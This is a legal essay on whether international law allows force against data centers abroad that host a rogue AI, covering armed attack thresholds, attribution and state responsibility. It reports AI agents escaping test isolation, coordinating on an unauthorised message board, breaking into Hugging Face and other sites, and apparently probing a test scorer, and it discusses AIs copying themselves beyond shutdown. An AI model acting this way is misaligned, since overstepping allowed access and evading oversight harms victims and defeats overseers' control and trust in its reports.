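# The Unwilling-or-Unable Doctrine and Force Against Data Centers Abroad That Host a Rogue AI

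## The question and the rules it falls under

The unwilling-or-unable doctrine is a disputed claim in international law. Its supporters hold that a state attacked by a group based in another state may use force against the group there, without the other state's consent, if that state will not or cannot stop the attacks. Governments have invoked the doctrine mainly against terrorist organisations. The state where the group is based has a separate legal duty, called due diligence, to take reasonable steps to keep harm from leaving its territory. A state that takes those steps meets the duty even if harm still occurs.

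States developed both sets of rules to address harm done by people. The rules are an awkward fit for a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of those who built or run it, with no person directing the harmful acts. The problem becomes acute when a government considers destroying the machines the AI runs on.

Suppose a company in one country builds an AI system and runs it on rented machines in a commercial data center in a second country (the host state). Without instructions from anyone, the system breaks into networks in a third country (the victim state), damages the power supply and disables equipment in several hospitals. The company can no longer stop it. The victim state has traced the attacks to the data center and has missiles that could reach it. It wants to know whether it may fire them, and whether the host state is responsible for letting the attacks continue.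 The country where the company is based (the developer's state) also has an interest, and perhaps more influence over the company than anyone else.

The answers depend heavily on how the host state behaves, and four cases cover most of the range.

- A host that cooperates. It takes the victim state's call, orders the data center to cut the power, or lets foreign engineers in to do it.
- A host that lacks the means. It agrees that somebody must stop the AI, but it has no engineers who can tell which servers to shut down, or no practical hold over the foreign firm that runs the building.
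- A host that shelters the AI. It knows what is happening and refuses to act, perhaps because it profits from the AI's work or enjoys the victim state's trouble.
- A host that does not know the AI is there. The AI occupies rented servers under an ordinary customer account, and nothing has drawn the authorities' attention to it.

A host state can move from one case to another within hours. A government that knows nothing about the AI has to decide how to respond once the victim state sends it evidence, and a government that promises to help may discover that it can't. The host does not direct the AI in any of the four cases. If it did, the AI would not be rogue, and the host would be using it to attack the victim state.

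### The ban on force and the ways around it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs, forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. A missile strike on a data center falls under this ban even if a private company owns the building, because the ban protects the state where the missile lands. A public threat to launch the missile can also violate it. The ban binds only states, so neither a company nor an AI can break it.

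International lawyers generally accept three exceptions, and the easiest is consent. Article 20 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, in the Centre for International Law's unofficial text (2001), provides that a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of another state's act towards it, so long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A host state that lets foreign engineers switch off servers has not agreed to an air strike, and consent to a strike on one building does not extend to others. The consent must also come from the state, because the rule protects the state, so a data center company cannot waive it by asking for a strike on its own building.

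The Security Council can also authorize force. Under Articles 39 to 42 of the Charter, it may find that a situation threatens the peace, order measures short of force, such as cutting communications, and turn to military action if it considers those measures inadequate. This route requires neither an armed attack nor wrongdoing by the host. A rogue AI that threatened several countries could plausibly count as a threat to the peace even if its host had cooperated fully.

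Such a decision is hard to get because it needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore block action against a data center on its own soil. This is a large gap, since the United States alone holds an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a market analysis cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

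Without consent or a Council decision, the victim state has to rely on self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of a member that suffers an armed attack to defend itself, alone or with the help of other states. A state defending itself must report its measures to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Most lawyers hold that only a grave use of force is an armed attack. On that view, a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

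Article 51 specifies that the victim of the attack is a member of the United Nations, but it does not specify the attacker. Defenders of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine rely on that omission. If the attacker need not be a state, they argue, an armed group can launch an armed attack, and the victim may use force against the group wherever it is. Their opponents reply that this means bombing the territory of a state that has attacked nobody, which Article 2(4) exists to prevent. A rogue AI makes the argument harder for both sides, since the attacker is not a group of people.

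### When a state answers for harm

The law of state responsibility determines whether the host state has done wrong. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, set out the general rules in 2001 in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The text is not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of it as a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when international law attributes an action or omission to it and that conduct breaches one of its international obligations.

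Attribution looks like the harder condition to meet in the rogue AI case. Members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, write in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That seems right as a starting point, because no official of the host state took part in the attack on the hospitals.

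But the victim state can complain about what the host's own officials failed to do, without attributing the AI's acts to the host. Attribution is the easy part of that claim, because Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state. That includes the inaction of the ministry that ignored the warning, the police who never visited the building and the regulator who could have ordered the operator to shut it down.

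To show a breach, the argument must establish that the host had a duty to act and did too little. The Articles do not create that duty. As the Commission explains in its United Nations commentary, they take the existence and content of a state's obligations as given, and supply only the framework for deciding whether the state has breached them and what follows. For cross-border harm, the natural source of such a duty is due diligence. The Partnership on AI claims only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. It adds that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and AI agents may act unpredictably. This caution is warranted, because the claim extends a general duty to a new kind of harm and the Partnership cites no court that has done so.

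### Permission to use force and breach by the host

Discussions of rogue AI tend to confuse whether the victim state may use force on the host's territory with whether the host has broken a duty it owes that state. The same evidence often bears on both questions (unanswered messages, a refusal to let inspectors in, an operator who carried on as before), and the word "unwilling" sounds like a finding of guilt. But answering yes to either question doesn't settle the other, as the host cases show.

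If the AI has only copied patient records and emptied some bank accounts, and the host state knows but does nothing, the host has probably breached its duty of due diligence. Under Article 30, a state responsible for a continuing wrong must end it. But such theft is very unlikely to count as an armed attack. The victim state may protest, demand reparation and take lawful measures without force, but the host's breach does not entitle it to fire a missile.

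A host that lacks the means to stop the AI is in the opposite position. Suppose it sends police to the building, asks its neighbours for engineers and works through the night, but the AI keeps cutting power to hospitals. The host has kept its duty, because lawyers judge that duty by effort. Yet under the doctrine it is "unable", which supposedly permits force on its territory. If the doctrine is good law, a government that has done nothing wrong may have to tolerate foreign missile strikes on its soil. This is one of the main reasons to question whether the doctrine is good law.

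A host state that consents to a strike may still be responsible for its earlier conduct. Its consent makes the strike lawful towards it, but if it ignored warnings about the data center for the previous six months, the victim state can still claim compensation for that neglect, unless it has given up the claim. A host that knows nothing about the rogue AI is harder to fault, at least if it had no reason to look, but its innocence does not by itself decide whether the victim state may defend itself.

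Both governments can also be in the wrong over the same data center. Article 21 excuses an act of self-defence only if it conforms to the Charter, and the host's fault cannot take the place of an armed attack. An unlawful strike also does not cancel the host's earlier breach.

### What a data center holds, and who controls it

Data centers that run the most advanced AI are very large and need a lot of power and cooling. Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). A rack of AI processors uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centers cannot supply without rebuilding. These needs tie the machines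 to fixed sites with known addresses, where an adversary can find and damage them.

The AI itself is harder to locate. It exists partly as model weights, a file of numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. It also exists as running copies, which processors create by loading the weights into memory and computing with them. One set of weights can support many copies at once. Only running copies can act, and cutting a data center's power stops the ones there but leaves the weights on its disks. Anyone with access to the weights, possibly including the AI, can send them over a network to other machines. The point about fixed addresses therefore holds better for a nation's AI industry, which is what Help Net Security was describing, than for a single AI that may already have copied itself elsewhere.

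Most of what runs in a commercial data center usually belongs to its customers, and one building may hold a bank's payment system, a hospital's records and a government's email. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) reported that apps and banking services went down after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Military work may run on the same machines. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, warns that the distinction between military and civilian targets gets harder to preserve as military and civilian work mix in shared cloud systems.

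Control is divided as well. One company may own the building, another may operate it, a third may rent processors from the operator, and the AI's developer may be the third company's customer. None of these companies has to be from the host state. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment value stands in for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects.

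The state that can switch off a data center may not be the state where it stands. The host state can claim jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home state can claim it because the operator is its national. Some states, including the United States and China, also have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments.

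This complicates the four cases. A host may count as unable to stop the AI even though the operator's head office, in another country, could stop it with one order. If the head office is in the victim state, that state can tell its own company to give the order, and it will have a hard time explaining why it needed to strike the data center.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, these questions were hypothetical. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that since July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have hacked companies and meddled with government websites without their makers' knowledge. The incident that drew the most attention was the intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem describes others in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation*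 (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and one broke into an Australian government site. She notes that these incidents have so far been between companies, or between companies and governments, but that they might soon involve relations between states.

The reported incidents were intrusions into computer systems, much less serious than the damage to hospitals and power supply in the scenario above, but they change the argument about foreseeability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving that a developer could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). He was talking about lawsuits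 against companies. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a host state that says it was taken by surprise, though no court has tested it.

Data centers also became targets in war that year, when Iranian strikes hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) describe the strikes as probably the first direct military attack on a large American cloud provider. Other writers have concentrated on whether data centers are lawful targets once a war is under way. ICT4Peace expressly leaves aside the legal questions about strikes on facilities in other countries.

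No government is known to have claimed a right to strike a data center to stop an AI that nobody controls. One may have done so without it becoming public, and a state considering such a strike might not announce it in advance. The nearest public statements concern AI that people do control. Iran's Revolutionary Guard reportedly called American technology and AI firms "legitimate targets" because they helped select and track people for assassination. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened American-owned AI data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed military action, presenting them as economic targets.

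The former US national security official Jacob Stokes has discussed attacks on Chinese data centers to keep China from being first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he ranks missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack, although the headline sounds like a recommendation to bomb. The AI he has in mind would be serving a rival government.

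## Whether an AI acting alone can commit an armed attack

The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51 but does not define the term. To invoke Article 51 against a rogue AI, a victim state has to show that the harm was grave enough and that an AI can be the attacker when no state or person directed it. Governments have published a good deal on how grave a cyber operation must be, but very little on attacks that no human ordered.

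### How grave the harm must be

The usual test for an armed attack comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided in 1986. The Court used an operation's "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks from less grave uses of force. In a common position for its 55 member states, the African Union explains that scale covers how long the attack lasted, what and where the targets were, and which weapons the attacker used. It defines effects as the extent of the damage.

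Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, surveyed how governments apply the law on resorting to force (the *jus ad bellum*) to hacking. Most judge hacking by its effects and treat it as they would a conventional weapon that had the same results. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life, and Norway gives the example of one that brings down an aircraft. The United States, however, holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, provided that the response is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this position on cyber operations. The United States could therefore find an armed attack where Switzerland would find only a lesser use of force.

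Cyberattacks more often disable systems than physically damage them, so much depends on whether loss of function counts as damage. Ireland, Italy and Singapore accept that it can. Singapore refers to a targeted operation that causes a long outage of its critical infrastructure. France accepts in principle that loss of function can count, but doubts that it does where the effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands has warned that there is no international consensus on calling a cyberattack an armed attack if it causes no deaths or physical damage, however serious its other consequences.

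Purely financial harm is a harder case still. Only France has said unambiguously that economic damage alone can be enough. Schmitt and Pakkam warn that governments wanting to follow France would find it difficult to explain why economic damage from hacking counts if the same damage from sanctions does not, since most states have always denied that economic sanctions are a use of force.

Whether the power cuts and disabled hospital equipment in the opening scenario were grave enough to count as an armed attack would depend on the damage. Nearly every government that has published a view would find the harm grave enough if the AI switched off ventilators and patients died. Most would probably reach the same conclusion if it wrecked transformers that take months to replace. Few would if hospitals ran on generators for an afternoon until engineers restored power.

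The *Tallinn Manual* is an influential study of international law and hacking, launched by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. It would count related small incidents together when judging whether an armed attack has occurred, if the same originator, or several acting in concert, carried them out. France and Singapore agree, and NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a cumulative set of malicious cyber activities could reach the level of an armed attack.

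Applying this rule requires knowing how many attackers there are. Suppose four hundred copies of one model each break into a different clinic. If the copies exchange messages and divide up the work, they are acting in concert in the ordinary sense. If they never communicate, and behave alike only because of their shared training, it is much less clear whether there is one originator or four hundred, or whether the originator is the company that trained them. The governments that adopted the rule were presumably thinking of human hackers.

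### What kind of attacker Article 51 requires

Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, and this seems to reflect the drafters' focus on other issues more than a deliberate choice. According to *Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019), the main discussions of the article concerned Latin American states, which wanted to protect their regional defence arrangements. The drafters did not discuss who could commit an armed attack.

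Gill and Tibori-Szabó found nothing in the treaties or legal writing from before the Second World War that confined self-defence to attacks by states. In 1905, the jurist Lassa Oppenheim treated it as obvious that a state could defend itself against a "body of armed men" preparing a raid in a neighbouring country, if appealing to that country's authorities was useless or would take too long. Lawyers who share Gill and Tibori-Szabó's view argue that the word "inherent" in Article 51 preserved this broader right. Their opponents reply that Article 2(4) regulates force between states, and that an exception to it must do the same.

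Governments disagree on whether a non-state actor can commit an armed attack. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom accept that one can do so by hacking. Brazil and the African Union recognise an armed attack only if it is attributable to a state. France generally does too, although it invoked self-defence against the Islamic State group in Syria, which it described as a "quasi-State". For governments that require a state, a rogue AI acting alone cannot commit an armed attack unless its acts can be treated as a state's own. The four kinds of host state differ little at this stage, because whether the host helps, delays, refuses or knows nothing does not make the harm graver or the AI a different kind of attacker.

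Governments that accept that non-state actors can commit armed attacks must still decide whether a rogue AI can be such an actor. Gill and Tibori-Szabó discuss autonomous armed groups that have some organisation, a common purpose and the ability to mount armed attacks without state support. A large set of cooperating AI agents could, at least on the surface, meet every part of that description. But Gill and Tibori-Szabó assume, as Oppenheim did, that the members are people.

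In a later textbook, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote, the same two lawyers accept that a cyber act with no immediate physical harm could be an armed attack, but only if it stopped a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period and was hard to reverse. They add that the act must be attributable to a state or an organised armed group. Unless software can form such a group, a rogue AI could stop a government from functioning for months without meeting their test for an armed attack.

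### Whether anyone has to intend the harm

A rogue AI may cause harm that its makers did not intend, and lawyers disagree about whether unintended harm can be a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most writers on the subject think a use of force requires intention, but argues that it does not.

The writers Buchan criticises mostly require hostile intent towards the particular state that suffers the harm. They cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the pilots carried out using outdated maps. China protested but did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and these writers infer that an honest mistake does not breach it. Buchan disagrees, noting that China condemned the bombing "whether deliberate or not" and that Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the Charter. This evidence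 is thin because, as he admits, none of the three specifically mentioned the ban. Recent government statements about hacking support his view better. Australia and New Zealand count the effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, and none of the statements he reviewed makes intention or negligence a condition.

If intention is not required, something else must keep states from being responsible for every accident, and for Buchan that is causation. The harm must be one that would not have happened but for the state's conduct, and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. A government whose surveillance drone crashes on a foreign village in a storm is responsible for a use of force if the storm was forecast, but not if it could not have been foreseen.

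The same reasoning applies to a government that plants a cyber weapon in an isolated foreign network. If a technician there accidentally releases it, Buchan would hold the government responsible for the damage elsewhere, even if it took reasonable steps to contain the weapon, because an escape was foreseeable. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, makes a similar point about Stuxnet, malware that spread beyond the industrial control systems it reportedly targeted. He adds a practical reason for dropping the intention requirement. When a machine-learning system does harm, investigators may be unable to determine whether anybody intended or foresaw it.

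Buchan's hardest case resembles that of a rogue AI. A state sends software into foreign networks to copy data, but the software learns from what it finds there and deletes the data or shuts the networks down. Buchan would hold the state responsible if it launched the software without reasonable confidence in how it would behave.

Buchan's argument only partly helps a victim state. It weakens the objection that an accident cannot be a use of force, but it concerns states that deploy AI, and in each of his main examples a government starts the causal chain. If a private company trains a system that then escapes, no state has launched anything to which his test could apply. His argument also concerns the ban on force in Article 2(4), and a breach of that ban does not always give the victim a right of self-defence.

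The evidence points both ways on whether an armed attack requires intent. Buchan notes that the *Tallinn Manual* experts count all the reasonably foreseeable effects of an operation when they decide whether it reaches the armed attack threshold. The International Court of Justice seemed to require specific intention as well in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. It rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because nobody had shown that the mine that struck one tanker was laid with the specific intention of harming American shipping. If specific intention is required, an AI that breaks into a hospital network looking for spare computing power has not committed an armed attack, even if patients die. The American government lists intent among the factors that states should weigh, and allows them to infer it from the circumstances.

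Van Benthem raises the problem of unintended harm under a related rule, the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. In her EJIL: Talk! post, she imagines a state's defensive AI carrying out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She argues that such a case makes it necessary to settle whether a breach of the duty requires any intent. Governments still dispute whether the duty exists as a separate rule of customary law, but she assumes for her analysis that it does.

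A state can breach the duty to respect another state's sovereignty by doing far less harm than an armed attack requires. On the *Tallinn Manual*'s account, which van Benthem uses, a state violates another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with its inherently governmental functions. An AI that altered a foreign tax authority's files could do this kind of harm while falling far short of an armed attack. But the duty binds states, and van Benthem's example, like Buchan's, involves a state that used the AI.

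### A dam, a virus and an armed group

The argument for treating a rogue AI as an attacker is that Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, and governments judge attacks by their consequences. A power cut that kills hospital patients does the same harm whether an army, a gang or a program causes it.

The argument that an AI acting alone cannot commit an armed attack starts from the fact that software has no legal personality. It cannot owe duties, stand trial or agree to a ceasefire. The law can treat it as a tool, so that any attack is attributed to the person who used it, or as a hazard, so that the event is an accident.

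Severe consequences alone can't make an event an armed attack. If a neglected dam in the host state burst and the flood killed two thousand people across the border, the scale and effects would exceed those of many armed attacks, yet it is hard to imagine a government claiming a right under Article 51 to bomb something upstream. Continuing danger doesn't change this, because a second dam on the same river might also be about to burst. Anyone who argues that a rogue AI is an attacker therefore has to identify a relevant difference between the AI and the dam.

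Whether a computer virus's damage counts as an attack depends on what a person did before losing control of the virus. If a criminal releases a virus against one country's banks and it spreads to another country's power stations, the attack is still the criminal's. If a researcher writes a virus for a laboratory test and it escapes by accident through a badly configured machine, nobody has attacked anyone. Most of the AI incidents reported in 2026 look more like the researcher's virus than the criminal's.

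Unlike a flood or a virus, an armed group chooses a target, looks for another way in when guards block the first, and continues until it gets what it came for or someone stops it. A rogue AI can do the same, which is the best reason for treating it differently from the dam. This supports a narrower claim than the one about consequences, namely that an armed attack requires conduct directed at a target but not a person directing it. The claim fits the ordinary meaning of "attack" reasonably well, since people talk about dog attacks without supposing that dogs have legal personality. But "armed attack" is a narrower term, and nobody thinks a dog can commit one against a state.

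Even the narrower claim extends Article 51 to something that no government seems to have publicly said it covers. The positions that Schmitt and Pakkam collected concern states and groups such as ISIS and Hamas. The African Union argues that exceptions to the ban on force should be read restrictively, and a broad reading here would expose the host state to missiles over an event for which nobody may be to blame. For now, the better view is probably that a rogue AI's acts, taken by themselves, are not an armed attack.

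That conclusion is tentative. Support for self-defence against non-state groups grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when NATO treated that right as applying against a terrorist organisation. A rogue AI that killed thousands of people could change governments' views just as quickly.

A government under attack may respond without considering whether an AI acting alone can commit an armed attack. In the first hours it will see hostile traffic from a foreign data center and will not know whether a person is behind it. The United States has warned that attackers can pose as somebody else or make their activity seem to come from another place. The victim government may well assume it faces a hostile state or a criminal gang, and may learn that nobody was in charge only after it has responded.

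### The Hugging Face intrusion

That evidence can come late, as it did in the best-documented case of AI agents attacking without instructions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were likely responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

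The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

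These large numbers describe the attackers, but the armed attack threshold depends on the harm to the victim. The reported harm was unauthorised access to a company's computer systems over about three days. Even governments that count loss of function toward the threshold look for something like a long outage of critical infrastructure, so the intrusion falls far short.

Private ownership of the target would not have ruled out an armed attack. Iran, for instance, holds that the ban on force protects vital national infrastructure whether it is publicly or privately owned. Location might have ruled one out, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States. If the machines on both sides were there too, the break-in was a matter for American police and courts, not for self-defence between states.

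A lawyer could cite the shared board as good evidence that the agents acted in concert, and argue that their acts should be added together. But the seven hundred contributions would still add up to only one break-in. Adding in the year's other incidents would be harder. Anthropic reported a fourth incident involving an early version of its model Claude in September, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts would need some link between Claude and OpenAI's agents before treating the two companies' incidents as one attack.

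The facts would have to be much worse to reach the threshold. Suppose the agents run in one country and use what they found at Hugging Face to get into networks in another.

- They copy the medical records of everyone in the victim state. This is still only theft, however large, and falls well short.
- They lock forty hospitals out of their own systems, and some patients die because doctors cannot see their charts. Lawyers who require a direct link between the hack and the harm might leave these deaths out. Those who, like Buchan, ask what was reasonably foreseeable would probably include them.
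- They shut down the national grid for six weeks without damaging any equipment. This fits Singapore's example closely. France would consider whether the effects were limited or reversible, and the Dutch warning about the lack of consensus applies in full if nobody dies.
- They disable the cooling of a nuclear reactor, and people are killed. This is New Zealand's own example, and the harm is grave enough on any published view.

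The harm in the reactor case is clearly grave enough to count as an armed attack. A victim state would still have to persuade others that seven hundred AI agents, whose developer had not told them to do this, can be an attacker under Article 51.

### Striking before the AI attacks

A government that discovers a dangerous AI in a foreign data center may not want to wait until it attacks. Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", but most states that have addressed the point accept that they may act against an imminent one. They disagree about what "imminent" means. The traditional view, which lawyers usually trace to the nineteenth-century *Caroline* incident, is that the attack must be about to begin. Australia and the United States prefer to consider whether the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and whether the victim will lose its last chance of an effective defence if it waits.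 Australia defends this approach by pointing out that an attacker could launch a devastating cyber operation in a split second.

Other governments are more cautious. France accepts action against an attack that will come "in an imminent and certain manner" but rejects preventive self-defence, meaning force against a merely possible threat. The African Union calls the question controversial and in need of further study.

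Australia's approach becomes very permissive when the attacker is an AI, because one of its two conditions, that the victim would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself, is nearly always met. Once an AI that can copy itself to other machines gets loose, a strike that would work today may be useless next week. The case for force then depends on whether the AI is clearly committed to attacking. A laboratory test in which a model shuts down a simulated power grid shows only what it is able to do. Messages in which its copies lay out a plan, or repeated attempts on the same control system, would be better evidence of commitment.

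Finding the AI inside a power company's network would not by itself establish an armed attack. Buchan concludes from state practice that placing software with attack capabilities in another state's networks is not itself a use of force, although it may be an unlawful threat of force. A rogue AI's unpredictability is much of what makes it frightening, but it also makes it harder to describe an attack as certain.

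The closest published analysis of a strike on an AI that has not yet attacked concerns a rival government's programme. In a summary of their chapter for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data on which China trains its AI, for instance by planting false data that skew what a model learns. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so the United States could not invoke self-defence.

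If a strategic rival's national AI programme is not an imminent attack, a powerful model that sits in a commercial data center and does what its developer wants is surely not one either. This conclusion applies less well to a model that has escaped and is probing foreign power stations. Corn and Jensen were not writing about that situation, and a government could argue that the AI's conduct is the evidence of commitment that a research programme lacks. The government would still have to answer the objection that an AI is not an attacker at all.

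Corn and Jensen also think that states can do much without any right of self-defence. They think most data poisoning would fall below a use of force, and that a carefully designed operation might also avoid the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. They would judge each case on its facts, and they say they are not recommending such operations. A victim state could try something similar against a rogue AI by corrupting the files it needs to run. But the state would have to be consistent about what counts as force. If it claims that the AI used force by making hospital computers stop working, the host state can claim that the victim state used force by making computers in its data center stop working.

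## When an AI's acts count as the acts of a state

A victim state can avoid most of the argument over whether an AI can be an attacker if it shows that the AI's acts are legally those of a state. This would meet Brazil's and the African Union's requirement that the attacker be a state, and nobody would need to decide whether software can form an armed group. The harm would still have to be grave enough to count as an armed attack.

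Articles 4 to 11 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state. Four routes to attribution matter for AI.

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as the army, the ministries and the courts.
- Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs a prison.
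- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

If no attribution rule applies, the conduct stays private, even if the state licenses the company involved, taxes it and buys its products.

The rules on state responsibility were written with people in mind. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state cannot be responsible for harm that does not originate in something a human being did or failed to do. Harm caused by AI rarely fails this test outright, since somebody chose to build the system, buy it or switch it on. But the operator of a system that reacts in milliseconds may have no real chance to alter the outcome, so Boutin looks instead to the official who decided to deploy it.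 With a rogue AI, the person who made the decisive choice may have worked for a private company, in which case the victim state needs some further link to a government.

### An AI run by a state's own forces

Suppose a country's cyber command uses an AI inside a rival's networks, and the AI moves on to a third country and shuts down its hospitals. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a simple case. The cyber command is a state organ, so its conduct is the state's under Article 4, whether a person or a machine carried out the step.

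The government would have a poor defence if it argued that nobody ordered the attack and nobody could stop it. Article 7 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and Article 4 doesn't require control over the particular operation. A state is responsible for a gunner who ignores an order to hold fire, so it would be odd if it could escape responsibility by replacing the gunner with a system that cannot take the order.

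Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result for weapons in wartime. She imagines an automated system guarding a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack approach after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders fire. Pacholska thinks an honest and reasonable mistake like this may not violate the law of war, in which case the state is not responsible. In the other version, the system fires without asking anyone, and she holds the state responsible because the commander chose to use a weapon that would attack without verifying its targets.

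Boutin argues that attribution depends on a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach, but Pacholska denies that state responsibility rests on causation at all. Although this difference hardly matters when a gun fires at the wrong people a minute after a commander activates it, it could matter a great deal if a military AI copied itself to a commercial data center abroad and attacked a power grid eight months later. Boutin's approach would require tracing the attack to whoever trained or released the system, while Pacholska's reasoning would focus on whether releasing it was itself wrongful.

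Neither writer discusses such an escape, and the answer is uncertain. The victim state would argue that the escape is a malfunction like any other and that the army is responsible for it. The army's government could reply that Article 7 applies only when an organ is acting in its official capacity, and that a copy pursuing unrelated aims on rented servers is no longer a military operation but a hazard the army let loose. The victim state has the stronger argument when the AI is still doing some version of its original job. Its argument is weaker if criminals stole the model and now run it, because the attacks are then the criminals' own.

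Pacholska also proposes treating future weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state that fields them, much like its organs. Otherwise the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongdoing, and she thinks it unfair to discipline a commander whose weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. She presents her proposal as a change to the law and denies that it would give machines moral standing. Boutin is wary of a similar idea because describing an AI as an independent agent lends support to claims that it has moral agency or legal personality.

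Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language that would hold a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber system causes within the limits of its authorised deployment. The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that its control over the system at deployment rated high on a scale they devised, and that the harm came from action outside the system's programmed limits. A rogue AI will usually be acting outside those limits. The clause could therefore let a careful state avoid responsibility that it would bear under Article 7.

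### When a state's own AI uses force by mistake

Even when an act is attributed to a state, the state can argue that it was an excusable mistake. Legal scholars have analysed three such accidents, all involving armed underwater drones that a state has authorised to fire in self-defence without human approval.

- In the flawed system case, the drones misread two foreign warships passing lawfully through the state's waters as an imminent attack, and sink them.
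- In the poisoned system case, a rival secretly corrupts the data on which the state trains its drones. They then fire on a third country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers aboard, and on its naval operations center.
- In the competitive system case, two countries' drones meet. One uses sonar to study the other, which jams the signal. The first drone treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second sinks it.

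If the ban on force imposes strict liability, the state in the flawed system case is responsible however careful it was. Some government practice points to a more forgiving rule. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and Britain, France, Germany, Brazil and others seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might be excusable, but only when the state must react on the spot, with no time to deliberate.

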